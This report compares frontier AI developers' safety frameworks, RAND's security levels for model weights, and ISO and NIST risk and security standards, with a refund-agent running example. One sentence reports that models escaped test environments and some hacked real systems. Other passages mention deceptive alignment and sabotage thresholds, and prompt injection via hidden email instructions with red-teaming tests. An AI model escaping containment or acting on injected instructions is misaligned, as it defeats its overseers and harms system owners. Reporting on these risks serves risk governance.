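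| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | The most capable state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
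| 5 | The most capable state agencies, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Defining levels by attacker has an advantage over listing controls because a level describes the result, which a team of hired attackers can test. A company can implement every control on a list and still be vulnerable. The levels may also stay useful for longer, although the figures in the last column probably won't. If AI makes skilled hacking cheaper, a small group can mount an attack that used to take a large one, and a company that leaves its controls unchanged drops to a lower level.

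RAND also focused on human attackers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems. A model running inside the company's network starts in roughly the same position as an insider.

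A company acting alone may be unable to reach Level 5. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cites RAND's view that this level of protection was "currently not possible".

Companies have since built RAND's levels into their frameworks. Google DeepMind, for example, expresses its security recommendations in these levels. The April 2026 version of its framework raised the standard for misuse risks from level 2 to a new "Level 2+", according to the frontierrisk newsletter's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Level 2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, which covers much of what separates level 2 from level 3.

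Anthropic built prototypes of its main systems that were cut off from outside networks, and ran workloads in them to measure how much such extreme security would reduce productivity. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", though it had not focused on comparable physical security. It also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help to expose tampering.

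### The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still current when the company updated its page on 2 December 2026. Google DeepMind lists 3.1 as the newest version of its policy. OpenAI has two documents. The Preparedness Framework, updated to version 2 in April 2025, sets the company's own thresholds. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach.

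| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 |
| Thresholds | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattack; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement |
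| Security for weights | Its own "ASL-3" standard or better | Level 2+ for misuse, with exceptions | Its own standards for each level |
| Who signs off | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
| If safeguards are not ready | A duty to delay only in two scenarios that involve competitors | The risk counts as unacceptable, with exceptions | No release at "High"; no further development at "Critical" |

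For each capability threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it will take itself and those it thinks the whole industry should take. The gap between the two is widest on security, where Anthropic's firm commitment falls short of its own recommendation. For models that could help a well-funded team design novel biological weapons, it recommends that developers reach roughly RAND level 4. It commits itself only to protections at least as strong as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it introduced with the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two aims, to make models harder to misuse and to protect their weights. But in 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3's security measures had to cover, so the standard didn't fully reach RAND level 3, let alone level 4.

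Google DeepMind accepts a risk only if its conditions are met. This looks stricter, but the conditions have wide exceptions. A model's security passes if it reaches the recommended level or matches what other developers apply to similar models, so a badly protected model would pass if the whole industry protected its weights badly. Google DeepMind can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Its deployment safeguards against misuse apply only to external release, not to internal use or further training. This follows from its focus on outside users, but it means that protection against intruders and malicious employees depends more on security.

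Version 3.1 also added "tracked capability levels", lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not yet severe. At the higher, critical levels, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough for a given use. According to ConductAtlas, a service that follows changes in companies' terms, such a model cannot be broadly released until a designated internal body has approved its safety case.

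OpenAI distinguishes most clearly between releasing a model and developing it. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the categories of European guidance more closely, setting risk tiers for cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

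Meta chose a different design in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. It started from catastrophic outcomes and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to bring one about. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that helps an attacker a great deal may stay below Meta's highest threshold if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Meta said it would stop development of a model that reached that threshold.

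None of these companies gives outsiders the final say. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, approve each risk report and any release that follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board and has no financial stake in Anthropic. The board and the trust must approve a report only when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. An extra check is sensible there because every company could make the same argument at once.

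### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic reaches this threshold if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and that AI doing the research is plausibly a major reason.

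Doubling means as much progress in one year as the earlier pace would have brought in two. Anthropic gives an example in which developers use three times as much computing power each year and algorithms become three times as efficient:

Baseline, one year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

Baseline, two years: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Gains multiply from year to year, so doubling the usual pace of 9-fold a year means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. An 18-fold gain would fall far short of that.

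The threshold is hard to apply, since no one can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the announcement, follows the dispute. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, which saw an unredacted version, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would give a gain of about 76 times instead of 81, a difference nobody can measure reliably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

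Anthropic settled the question on 10 November in a filing for investors, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true. Acting on a forecast is wise in principle, because by the time a faster trend shows up in the data, the research behind it is over. But outsiders can't check this forecast, and Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which models it expects or when.

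The safeguards on the "then" side were only partly ready. Anthropic's policy calls for comprehensive records of its AI development, with AI searching them for threats, which it calls "eyes on everything". The target date in its roadmap is 1 January 2027, and most of a long list of security improvements is due by 1 July 2027. The policy also calls for automated or internal attackers that outperform the public contests, which Anthropic had achieved, and for systematic assessments of its models' behaviour, which it was carrying out. In the roadmap, Anthropic had said that automated research could arrive "as soon as early 2027" and that it expected to complete most of the goals by then.

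The old kind of promise about this threshold might have forced Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were unfinished. Under version 3.4, it has to delay for lack of safeguards in only two scenarios. In the first, Anthropic has a model that reaches the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic must match them. Neither scenario applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most likely situation and is also the most dangerous.

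### What the companies loosened and tightened

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original version as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, replaced this with two columns, one of which contains industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic now says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

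Anthropic justified removing the promise as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so it removed the promise before keeping it had caused any such loss. The removal can be read as honesty about what Anthropic would really do, or as backing away from the commitment before it was tested.

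In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's new policy contains "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but also decides what counts as a good argument. Anthropic partly concedes this, writing that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's and that it would prefer third parties to judge all developers' arguments.

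Anthropic accepted more scrutiny in exchange for dropping its promise. It has to publish a risk report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the research threshold and important parts are missing from the public version. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand a review at other times, and it approves the choice of reviewers. These are real gains, and METR's figure of 1.97 shows that a reviewer with access can find things that other readers can't. But reviewers have no way to make the company hold a model back except by embarrassing it.

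Several smaller changes also gave Anthropic more room:

- In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It said that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over good ones.
- In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop, in the same month that it first applied the standard.
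- In July 2026 it specified that the research threshold is not met if AI speeds up research a lot while overall progress stays level or slows. It wanted the threshold to capture runaway self-improvement.
- In the same revision it stopped sharing fully unredacted risk reports with all its regular-clearance staff. At least 200 employees still get them, and the rest see a version with few redactions.

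Anthropic defended the change on insiders by arguing that the main danger from weapons knowledge was many people using an unguarded model. It thought that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. But an insider who posted the weights online would permanently give everyone an unguarded model, while Anthropic can repair a jailbreak once it finds out about it. Whether the exclusion was reasonable therefore depends on how likely an insider is to do this, which Anthropic did not estimate.

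Google DeepMind has tightened its framework mostly by adding to it. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The second, from February 2025, added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers would not accept. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions in Version 3.0, released that September, to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. In Version 3.1, the company raised the security level for misuse and began to track some risks earlier.

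OpenAI has loosened some parts of its framework and tightened others. The first version let the company continue developing a model only if the risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, as OpenAI (2025) restated for the Paris summit. Version 2 kept the idea of stopping at the top level, but dropped persuasion as a risk category with thresholds of its own. Harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, was later included as a tier in the 2026 document that OpenAI wrote with the new laws in mind. Version 2 also added a clause letting OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

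All three companies have made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Each can fairly argue that a company that holds back alone may only lose the market to a less careful competitor. But if each uses the others' standards to justify lowering its own, all three can lower their standards together without breaking their frameworks.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, nine months after giving up its general promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model's public release by six weeks and limited employees' use of it, Johnson reports. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the filters against misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model, and that the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using its most advanced models to train new ones.

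The decision counts against the strongest version of Mowshowitz's criticism, since Anthropic accepted a commercial cost that version 3.4 probably did not require. Johnson mentions hacking as one of the dangers, and the policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, though Anthropic does say in the general wording that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases its specific commitments don't cover.

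In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", yet argues that developers need to slow down. His position is therefore less settled than the word "pause" in the news coverage suggests. He wants legislation to limit how fast every company develops AI, which fits the reason Anthropic gave in February, that one company's restraint achieves little by itself. Until there is such a law, Anthropic decides how long its delay lasts, and its competitors have not promised it that they will wait.

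## ISO/IEC 23894 and related international standards

A company can change its own framework whenever it likes, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, but national standards bodies vote on the text of an international standard. ISO publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so their numbers begin with "ISO/IEC". The two bodies published ISO/IEC 23894, their 26-page standard on AI risk management, on 6 February 2023. It applies to organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI, including both Anthropic and a shop with an agent that pays refunds. The European edition, ISO/IEC (2024), has the same text.

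### How ISO/IEC 23894 extends ISO 31000

ISO 31000:2018 gives general guidelines for managing any kind of risk, such as fire, fraud or a fall in sales. ISO/IEC 23894:2023, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management*, keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds guidance on AI where the committee judged it necessary. Clause 4 covers principles, clause 5 the framework (how an organisation builds risk management into its work) and clause 6 the process for handling particular risks.

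In many places, ISO/IEC 23894 adds nothing to ISO 31000:2018. Three of the eight principles carry the remark "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". Eight of the twelve sections in clause 5 consist of a single sentence referring the reader to ISO 31000. A company using ISO/IEC 23894 therefore needs ISO 31000 as well, because the newer standard provides little more than headings for integration, evaluation and improvement.

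Many of the additions to the other five principles concern how quickly AI changes. Some systems keep learning while people use them, so an assessment made at release can go out of date even if no engineer changes the system. Records of past failures may also be scarce. ISO/IEC advises developers to track how others use their systems, but concedes that contracts and intellectual property can limit what they can see.

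### Whose risk it is

In ISO 31000, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. People who work on AI safety usually use the word only for harm. ISO/IEC warns in a note that this difference "can often cause confusion".

The difference can change the result of an assessment. Suppose the shop's agent rejects 200 valid refund claims a month, worth $40 each, so the shop keeps $8,000 a month that it owes customers. If the shop's only objective is to spend less on refunds, the error looks like a success, at least until customers start to leave. If fairness is also an objective, the error is a harm that the shop has to address.

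*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) criticises ISO more generally for concentrating on organisational objectives, whereas the European Union's AI Act concentrates on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. This is only partly fair to ISO/IEC 23894, which advises organisations to consider effects on privacy, employment and human rights. But each organisation still chooses its own objectives, and so decides how much those effects count.

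### Clause 5: preparing the organisation

Under clause 5, an organisation prepares to manage AI risk before it assesses any particular system. Its governing body, usually a board, sets the risk appetite (how much risk the organisation is willing to take) and then delegates decisions about individual risks to managers.

ISO/IEC suggests that top managers consider issuing statements of their commitment to managing AI risk, to give customers and others more confidence in them. A published frontier safety framework can serve as such a statement. Managers should also identify who has the authority to deal with AI risks and who is responsible for setting up and monitoring the process for managing them. They also have to provide specialised resources, which for AI may include more training.

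The longest AI-specific additions are two tables on the organisation's context. One covers its surroundings, such as laws, contracts and public expectations. For example, a company that promises customers a certain quality of service should consider whether a system that keeps learning might stop delivering it. The other covers the organisation itself, where staff may lose expertise as they rely more on AI, and ready-made tools let people build AI systems without fully understanding them. ISO/IEC also suggests comparing an AI system with whatever it replaces, which is sensible because the old system had risks too.

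For most of the rest of clause 5, the organisation follows ISO 31000 by building risk management into ordinary decisions, checking periodically whether the arrangements work, and changing them if they don't. By the end of the clause, it should have a statement of commitment, named people, a budget, a written description of its context and a date for the next review.

### Clause 6: handling a particular risk

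Clause 6 resembles the middle steps of the nine-step route from principle to evidence. The table applies the clause to the refund agent, using that example's invented numbers and adding an invented limit of $100 a month.

| Step | What the organisation does | What it produces | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and context | Finds out where it develops or uses AI, and for what purpose | An inventory and a statement of scope | The agent, its mailbox, the customer database and the payment service |
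| Risk criteria | Decides how much risk is acceptable | Written limits | An expected loss of at most $100 a month |
| Identification | Looks for assets, risk sources, events, existing controls and consequences | A list of risks | Hidden instructions in an email cause a false refund |
| Analysis | Estimates consequences and likelihood | An estimate for each risk | $5,000 a month |
| Evaluation | Compares the estimates with the criteria | A decision on which risks to treat, and in what order | Above the limit, so the shop must act |
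| Treatment | Chooses among the options and plans the work | A treatment plan | An email filter and a $100 cap, leaving $25 a month |
| Monitoring and review | Checks whether the controls work and the risk has changed | Test results and revised estimates | New attack tests and an alert for sudden rises in refunds |
| Recording and reporting | Keeps the results and passes them on | Records and reports | A dated file that includes who accepted the remaining $25 |

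Communication and consultation continue throughout. ISO/IEC notes that an AI system may affect more people than its owner first expected, including outsiders who were not consulted. It also recommends paying particular attention to individual projects, because AI systems can be complex, opaque and unpredictable. A team that learns something important on one project should report it to the managers who set policy for all projects.

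The five parts of the identification step come from NIST's mapping of ISO/IEC 23894 to its own framework. The standard has no fixed list of risks like the 15 in Google's risk map. A team that uses both could take prompt injection from Google's map and then use the ISO steps to work out how much it would harm this shop.

The shop could complete every step, keep excellent records and still produce a badly wrong estimate. The $25 in the table, for instance, does not account for a fraudster who repeats a wording that works. For help choosing an assessment technique, the shop would have to turn to another standard, IEC 31010.

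"Treatment" is also a broader word than "mitigation". It includes accepting a risk or transferring it, for example by buying insurance, as well as reducing it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues avoid the word "treatment" because accepting or transferring a risk doesn't reduce harm. Insurance against data leaks would cover the shop's losses, but it wouldn't keep customers' addresses private.

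### The three annexes

Annex A of ISO/IEC 23894 contains objectives that an organisation might set for its AI. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, lists eleven. Seven are close to the principles that companies have already endorsed: safety, security, robustness, privacy, fairness, accountability, and transparency together with explainability. The other four are AI expertise, good training and test data, ease of maintenance and environmental impact. Organisations still need to translate these objectives into controls, as they do with the principles.

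Annex B covers risk sources, the things that can give rise to a risk. ANSI lists seven:

- a complex environment
- lack of transparency and explainability
- the level of automation
- machine learning itself
- hardware problems
- problems in the system's life cycle
- technology that is not ready for use

None of these headings mentions attackers, so they suit a team worried about a system failing by itself better than one worried about fraudsters. A security team will need a more specific list.

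Annex C gives an example of how the risk management process maps to the stages of an AI system's life cycle. This is useful because an assessment's scope and criteria depend on which stages a project includes. A team that only buys and runs a model needs a different assessment from the team that trained it.

All three annexes of ISO/IEC 23894 are "informative", ISO's term for background material. The main text is also guidance, so a company can say it follows the standard but cannot get certified to it.

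### ISO/IEC 42001: requirements and certificates

Companies that want a certificate use ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so its auditable requirements concern how an organisation runs its processes. It covers many of the same topics as ISO/IEC 23894, but states them as requirements, using the word "shall". *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023) requires an organisation to set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and to design its assessment process so that repeated assessments can give consistent, valid and comparable results. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. For advice on how to do this, ISO/IEC refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894.

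The requirements partly answer the complaint about organisational objectives. An organisation has to assess the consequences of a risk for individuals and societies as well as for itself. It also needs a separate process for assessing how its AI systems, and foreseeable misuse of them, could affect people. In the refund agent example, the shop would have to consider the customers whose valid claims the agent rejected, even if those rejections saved the shop money.

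Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, unlike the annexes of ISO/IEC 23894, is a formal part of the standard. It contains 38 controls under nine objectives (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 and can add its own, but it must check its chosen controls against the list for omissions. It then writes a statement of applicability, which records the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A shop that buys its model might exclude controls intended for model developers and explain why they don't apply.

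A company seeking certification hires a certification body, since ISO does not certify companies itself. A separate accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. The auditors read the company's documents, then interview staff and examine records to see whether people do what the documents describe. If the company has failed to meet a requirement, which ISO calls a nonconformity, it must correct the failure and address the cause. The company must also audit itself and have its top managers review the results. Certification is voluntary. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

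A company writes its own risk criteria, so auditors do not decide how much risk is too much. Dhiman observes that the meaning of "unacceptable" must come from the context, a contract or the law. A developer with a very high tolerance for risk could therefore pass if it applied its criteria consistently. Frontier safety frameworks have nearly the opposite weakness. Anthropic and Google DeepMind name abilities they consider dangerous, but outsiders have little power to enforce the consequences. A company with both an audited risk process and a frontier safety framework would still need to connect them, for instance by writing its capability thresholds into the risk criteria that auditors examine.

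A company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024 for four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Textract reads text from scanned documents and Transcribe turns speech into text, so these two have little to do with the severe risks in Amazon's frontier safety framework. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Customers who rely on such a certificate should read the scope statement and, if the company will share it, the statement of applicability, to learn which products and controls the auditors looked at.

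### Standards for security and impact assessment

ISO/IEC 27001, whose current edition dates from 2022, is the certifiable standard for information security. It has the same clause structure as ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can run both as one system and reuse much of the paperwork. It covers all kinds of information, so it applies to model weights as it does to any other valuable secret, but the company has to work out for itself what is unusual about protecting them. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on the impact assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

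ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, is the newest of the group and was published on 14 October 2026. It is much closer to Google's Secure AI Framework than the other ISO documents are. *ISO/IEC 27090*, a review on the specialist website ISO27001security, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. The standard spends about a page on each attack, its possible effects, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex matches the attacks to assets and life cycle stages.

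The reviewer finds two gaps in the standard. First, it largely leaves out accidents and insiders. This is serious for a frontier developer, since the controls that Anthropic planned for its weights, such as a colleague's approval for each access, were partly protection against its own staff. Second, it covers attacks that concern the owner of an AI system, but not people who use the system to harm others. A user who gets a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon may leave the owner's system intact, so companies need their frontier safety frameworks to address this kind of misuse.

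The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) also has a baseline standard for AI security. In April 2025 it published 13 principles, building on a British government code of practice, as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It has since turned them into a European standard, EN 304 223. Many of the provisions use the word "shall", so a customer could write them into a contract more easily than the advice in ISO/IEC 27090.

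### How a standard is made and revised

ISO develops a standard in six stages. The first is a proposal, and AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* explains that the proposal's backers have to show a need for the standard, for example in the market. A working group of experts then prepares a draft, and the committee comments on it and seeks consensus. At the fourth stage, the enquiry, all national members can vote. A final approval vote may follow, and then ISO publishes the standard.

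The enquiry is the most demanding vote. Under ISO rules, members have three months to vote. To pass, a draft needs the support of at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Because that limit counts all votes, countries that took no part in writing the draft can change the result. Suppose 30 countries take part in the committee, and 21 vote yes and nine vote no. The draft has 70% in favour, which meets the two-thirds requirement. If another 20 countries also vote and four of them vote no, 13 of the 50 votes are against, or 26%, and the draft goes back to the committee.

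Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II* training slides give a default schedule of 24 months to the enquiry draft and up to 36 months to publication. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years. The committee began work in 2022, and ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft in March 2024. The enquiry draft, ISO/IEC (2025), appeared in April 2025, with German comments open until July. The final draft, ISO/IEC (2026), followed in March 2026, and ISO/IEC published the standard that October. During those four years, Google launched its Secure AI Framework and released a second version with guidance on agents.

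ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* attributes the slowness to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree on something worthwhile. That agreement has some value because a company that wants to change an inconvenient ISO standard has to persuade several dozen countries, whereas Google can reassign responsibility for rogue actions by editing a web page. The need for agreement also makes it hard to correct a standard quickly when the technology changes.

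A standard comes up for review at least every five years. According to the OECD, if the committee has done nothing by then, a ballot starts automatically, and national members report whether they use the standard and whether it needs revision. ISO/IEC's page for ISO/IEC 23894 lists the 2023 edition as current. The deadline for its review is February 2028, though the committee could start earlier. ISO (2019) acknowledges in its guide to these reviews that in some fields experts are already thinking ahead when a standard comes out.

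### Why most of these standards predate general-purpose models

According to the dates listed for ISO/IEC (2023), ISO/IEC 23894 was already a draft in January 2022, about ten months before ChatGPT was released. ISO/IEC 42001 came out a year after ChatGPT, but its committee had been working for much longer. Ziosi and colleagues say that most AI risk management standards, including these two, were developed for narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task.

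This matters most at the first step of the process, where an organisation describes what its system is for. The shop can do this in a sentence, because its agent answers emails and pays refunds. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything that millions of users will do with it, and what the model can do depends partly on the prompts and tools they give it. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Frontier developers avoid part of this problem by starting from a few severe harms, which makes the task manageable but leaves out any harms they did not select.

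The older standards have some use for general-purpose models. Their steps are broad enough that a developer could treat "helps novices make a biological weapon" as an event and a capability threshold as one of its risk criteria. But the standards lack detail on how to test for such an ability or how strong the safeguards should be.

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification on risks in generative AI, ISO/IEC NP TS 25568 (2024), which will cover objectives, risk sources, analysis, treatment and controls. They opened the ballot on the project on 30 October 2024, and by 8 May 2026 it had reached the committee draft, the third of six stages. They are also amending ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 standard from which ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 both take their AI terms. The amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), will add generative AI and has a listed publication date of March 2027.

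## NIST guidance on AI risk and AI security

NIST is a single agency within the US Department of Commerce, so in principle it can work much faster than ISO, which needs votes from several dozen countries to publish a standard. Anyone can download NIST's documents for free. Its guidance on AI risk management covers any harm an AI system might do to people, from unfair decisions to leaks of private data. Its guidance on AI security deals mostly with attackers, and adapts what NIST has written for ordinary computer systems over several decades. All of this guidance is voluntary, though some US state laws refer to it.

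### Why newer NIST documents say "SI"

NIST's newest titles use "SI", for "super intelligence", where older ones use "AI". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026 in Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page that NIST renamed on 20 October, all executive departments and agencies have to use the new term, but documents issued earlier keep their wording. The AI Risk Management Framework therefore still has its old title. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NASA is making the same change, and its introduction to AI by Friesen (2024) now has the title *What is Super Intelligence?*

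The new term doesn't change what the documents cover, but it can mislead. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that the term already had a technical meaning. Researchers use it for AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, whereas NIST's "SI systems" include software that sorts job applications. The abbreviation can also confuse security staff, because "SI" has long stood for "System and Information Integrity" in NIST's list of security controls. Control SI-04, for instance, covers monitoring any computer system.

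### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress asked for a framework in a 2020 law, and NIST released *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) on 26 January 2023, eleven days before ISO/IEC 23894 came out. It is meant for organisations of any size in any sector. NIST begins with seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- It does its job correctly and consistently.
- It does not endanger people or property.
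- It withstands attacks and recovers from failures, which NIST calls "secure and resilient".
- Somebody answers for it, and information about it is available.
- People can find out how it works and what its outputs mean.
- It protects privacy.
- It treats people fairly, and those responsible for it keep harmful bias under control.

These are hardly more specific than the OECD principles. NIST's four functions are more practical, and the table applies them to the shop's refund agent.

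| Function | What the organisation does | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | The shop names a manager who can switch the agent off |
| Map | Works out the context, who could be affected and what could go wrong | The team notes that the agent might reject valid claims |
| Measure | Tests and tracks the risks it has found | Testers send the agent emails with hidden instructions |
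| Manage | Decides which risks to deal with first, and how | The shop caps refunds and plans its response to an attack |

Govern applies throughout, while an organisation can carry out the other three functions for a particular system or stage of development. This resembles the division between clauses 5 and 6 of ISO/IEC 23894. NIST publishes a table, called a crosswalk, that matches the parts of the two documents.

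NIST divides the four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Most subcategories describe a result but not how to achieve it. An organisation can find suggestions in the framework's companion Playbook or in a profile, which applies the framework to one technology, sector or use.

### The Generative AI Profile

The first such profile concerns generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) reports that NIST released the profile on 26 July 2024 with several other AI documents, meeting a deadline set by President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the profile.

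The profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false answers that the system presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- problems in how people work with AI, such as relying on it too much
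- loss of information integrity, for example through disinformation
- information security, including help for hackers
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- poorly checked data and components from suppliers

Frontier safety frameworks concentrate on the first of these and on help for hackers, and mostly don't address the other items. The profile also suggests more than 200 actions. NIST links each action to a subcategory of its AI Risk Management Framework and to the risks the action should reduce.

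### One subcategory, followed down to an action

Subcategory 2.7 of the Measure function covers the characteristic "secure and resilient", and under it an organisation evaluates the system's security and resilience and documents the results. An organisation could claim to have done this with a one-page memo.

The Playbook suggests tracking figures such as how often unusual events occur and how long attackers need to get past the defences. The Generative AI Profile is more specific. Under Measure 2.7, it suggests red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and names attacks to try, including prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction. It also suggests verifying that fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) has not weakened the model's safeguards.

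NIST's guidance gets no more specific than this. For the shop's email filter, it describes the kind of test and the kind of attack, but the shop has to decide how many attacks to try and how many may succeed. Similarly, the time attackers need would be a good control indicator for a frontier developer, but someone has to set a minimum number of hours before the developer can use it to decide whether to release a model.

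The vagueness is justified because the same text has to serve hospitals, banks and shops. Curry and Beanish could suggest exact settings for Google Cloud because they were writing for users of one company's products. Still, a company that says it "follows the NIST framework" tells its customers very little unless it also says which actions it took and what results it got.

### Secure development, attacks and misuse

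NIST's second line of work gives organisations more detail on security. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AI Risk Management Framework covers responsible use broadly and refers readers to NIST's cybersecurity documents for security risks.

SP 800-218A, written for software engineers, adds advice on generative AI and powerful general-purpose models to NIST's existing practices for secure software development. It advises developers, for example, to check training data for signs of tampering before using it and to protect model weights against unauthorised access and changes. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, SP 800-218A also identifies which parts of a model matter most for security. It most closely matches the infrastructure part of Google's risk map.

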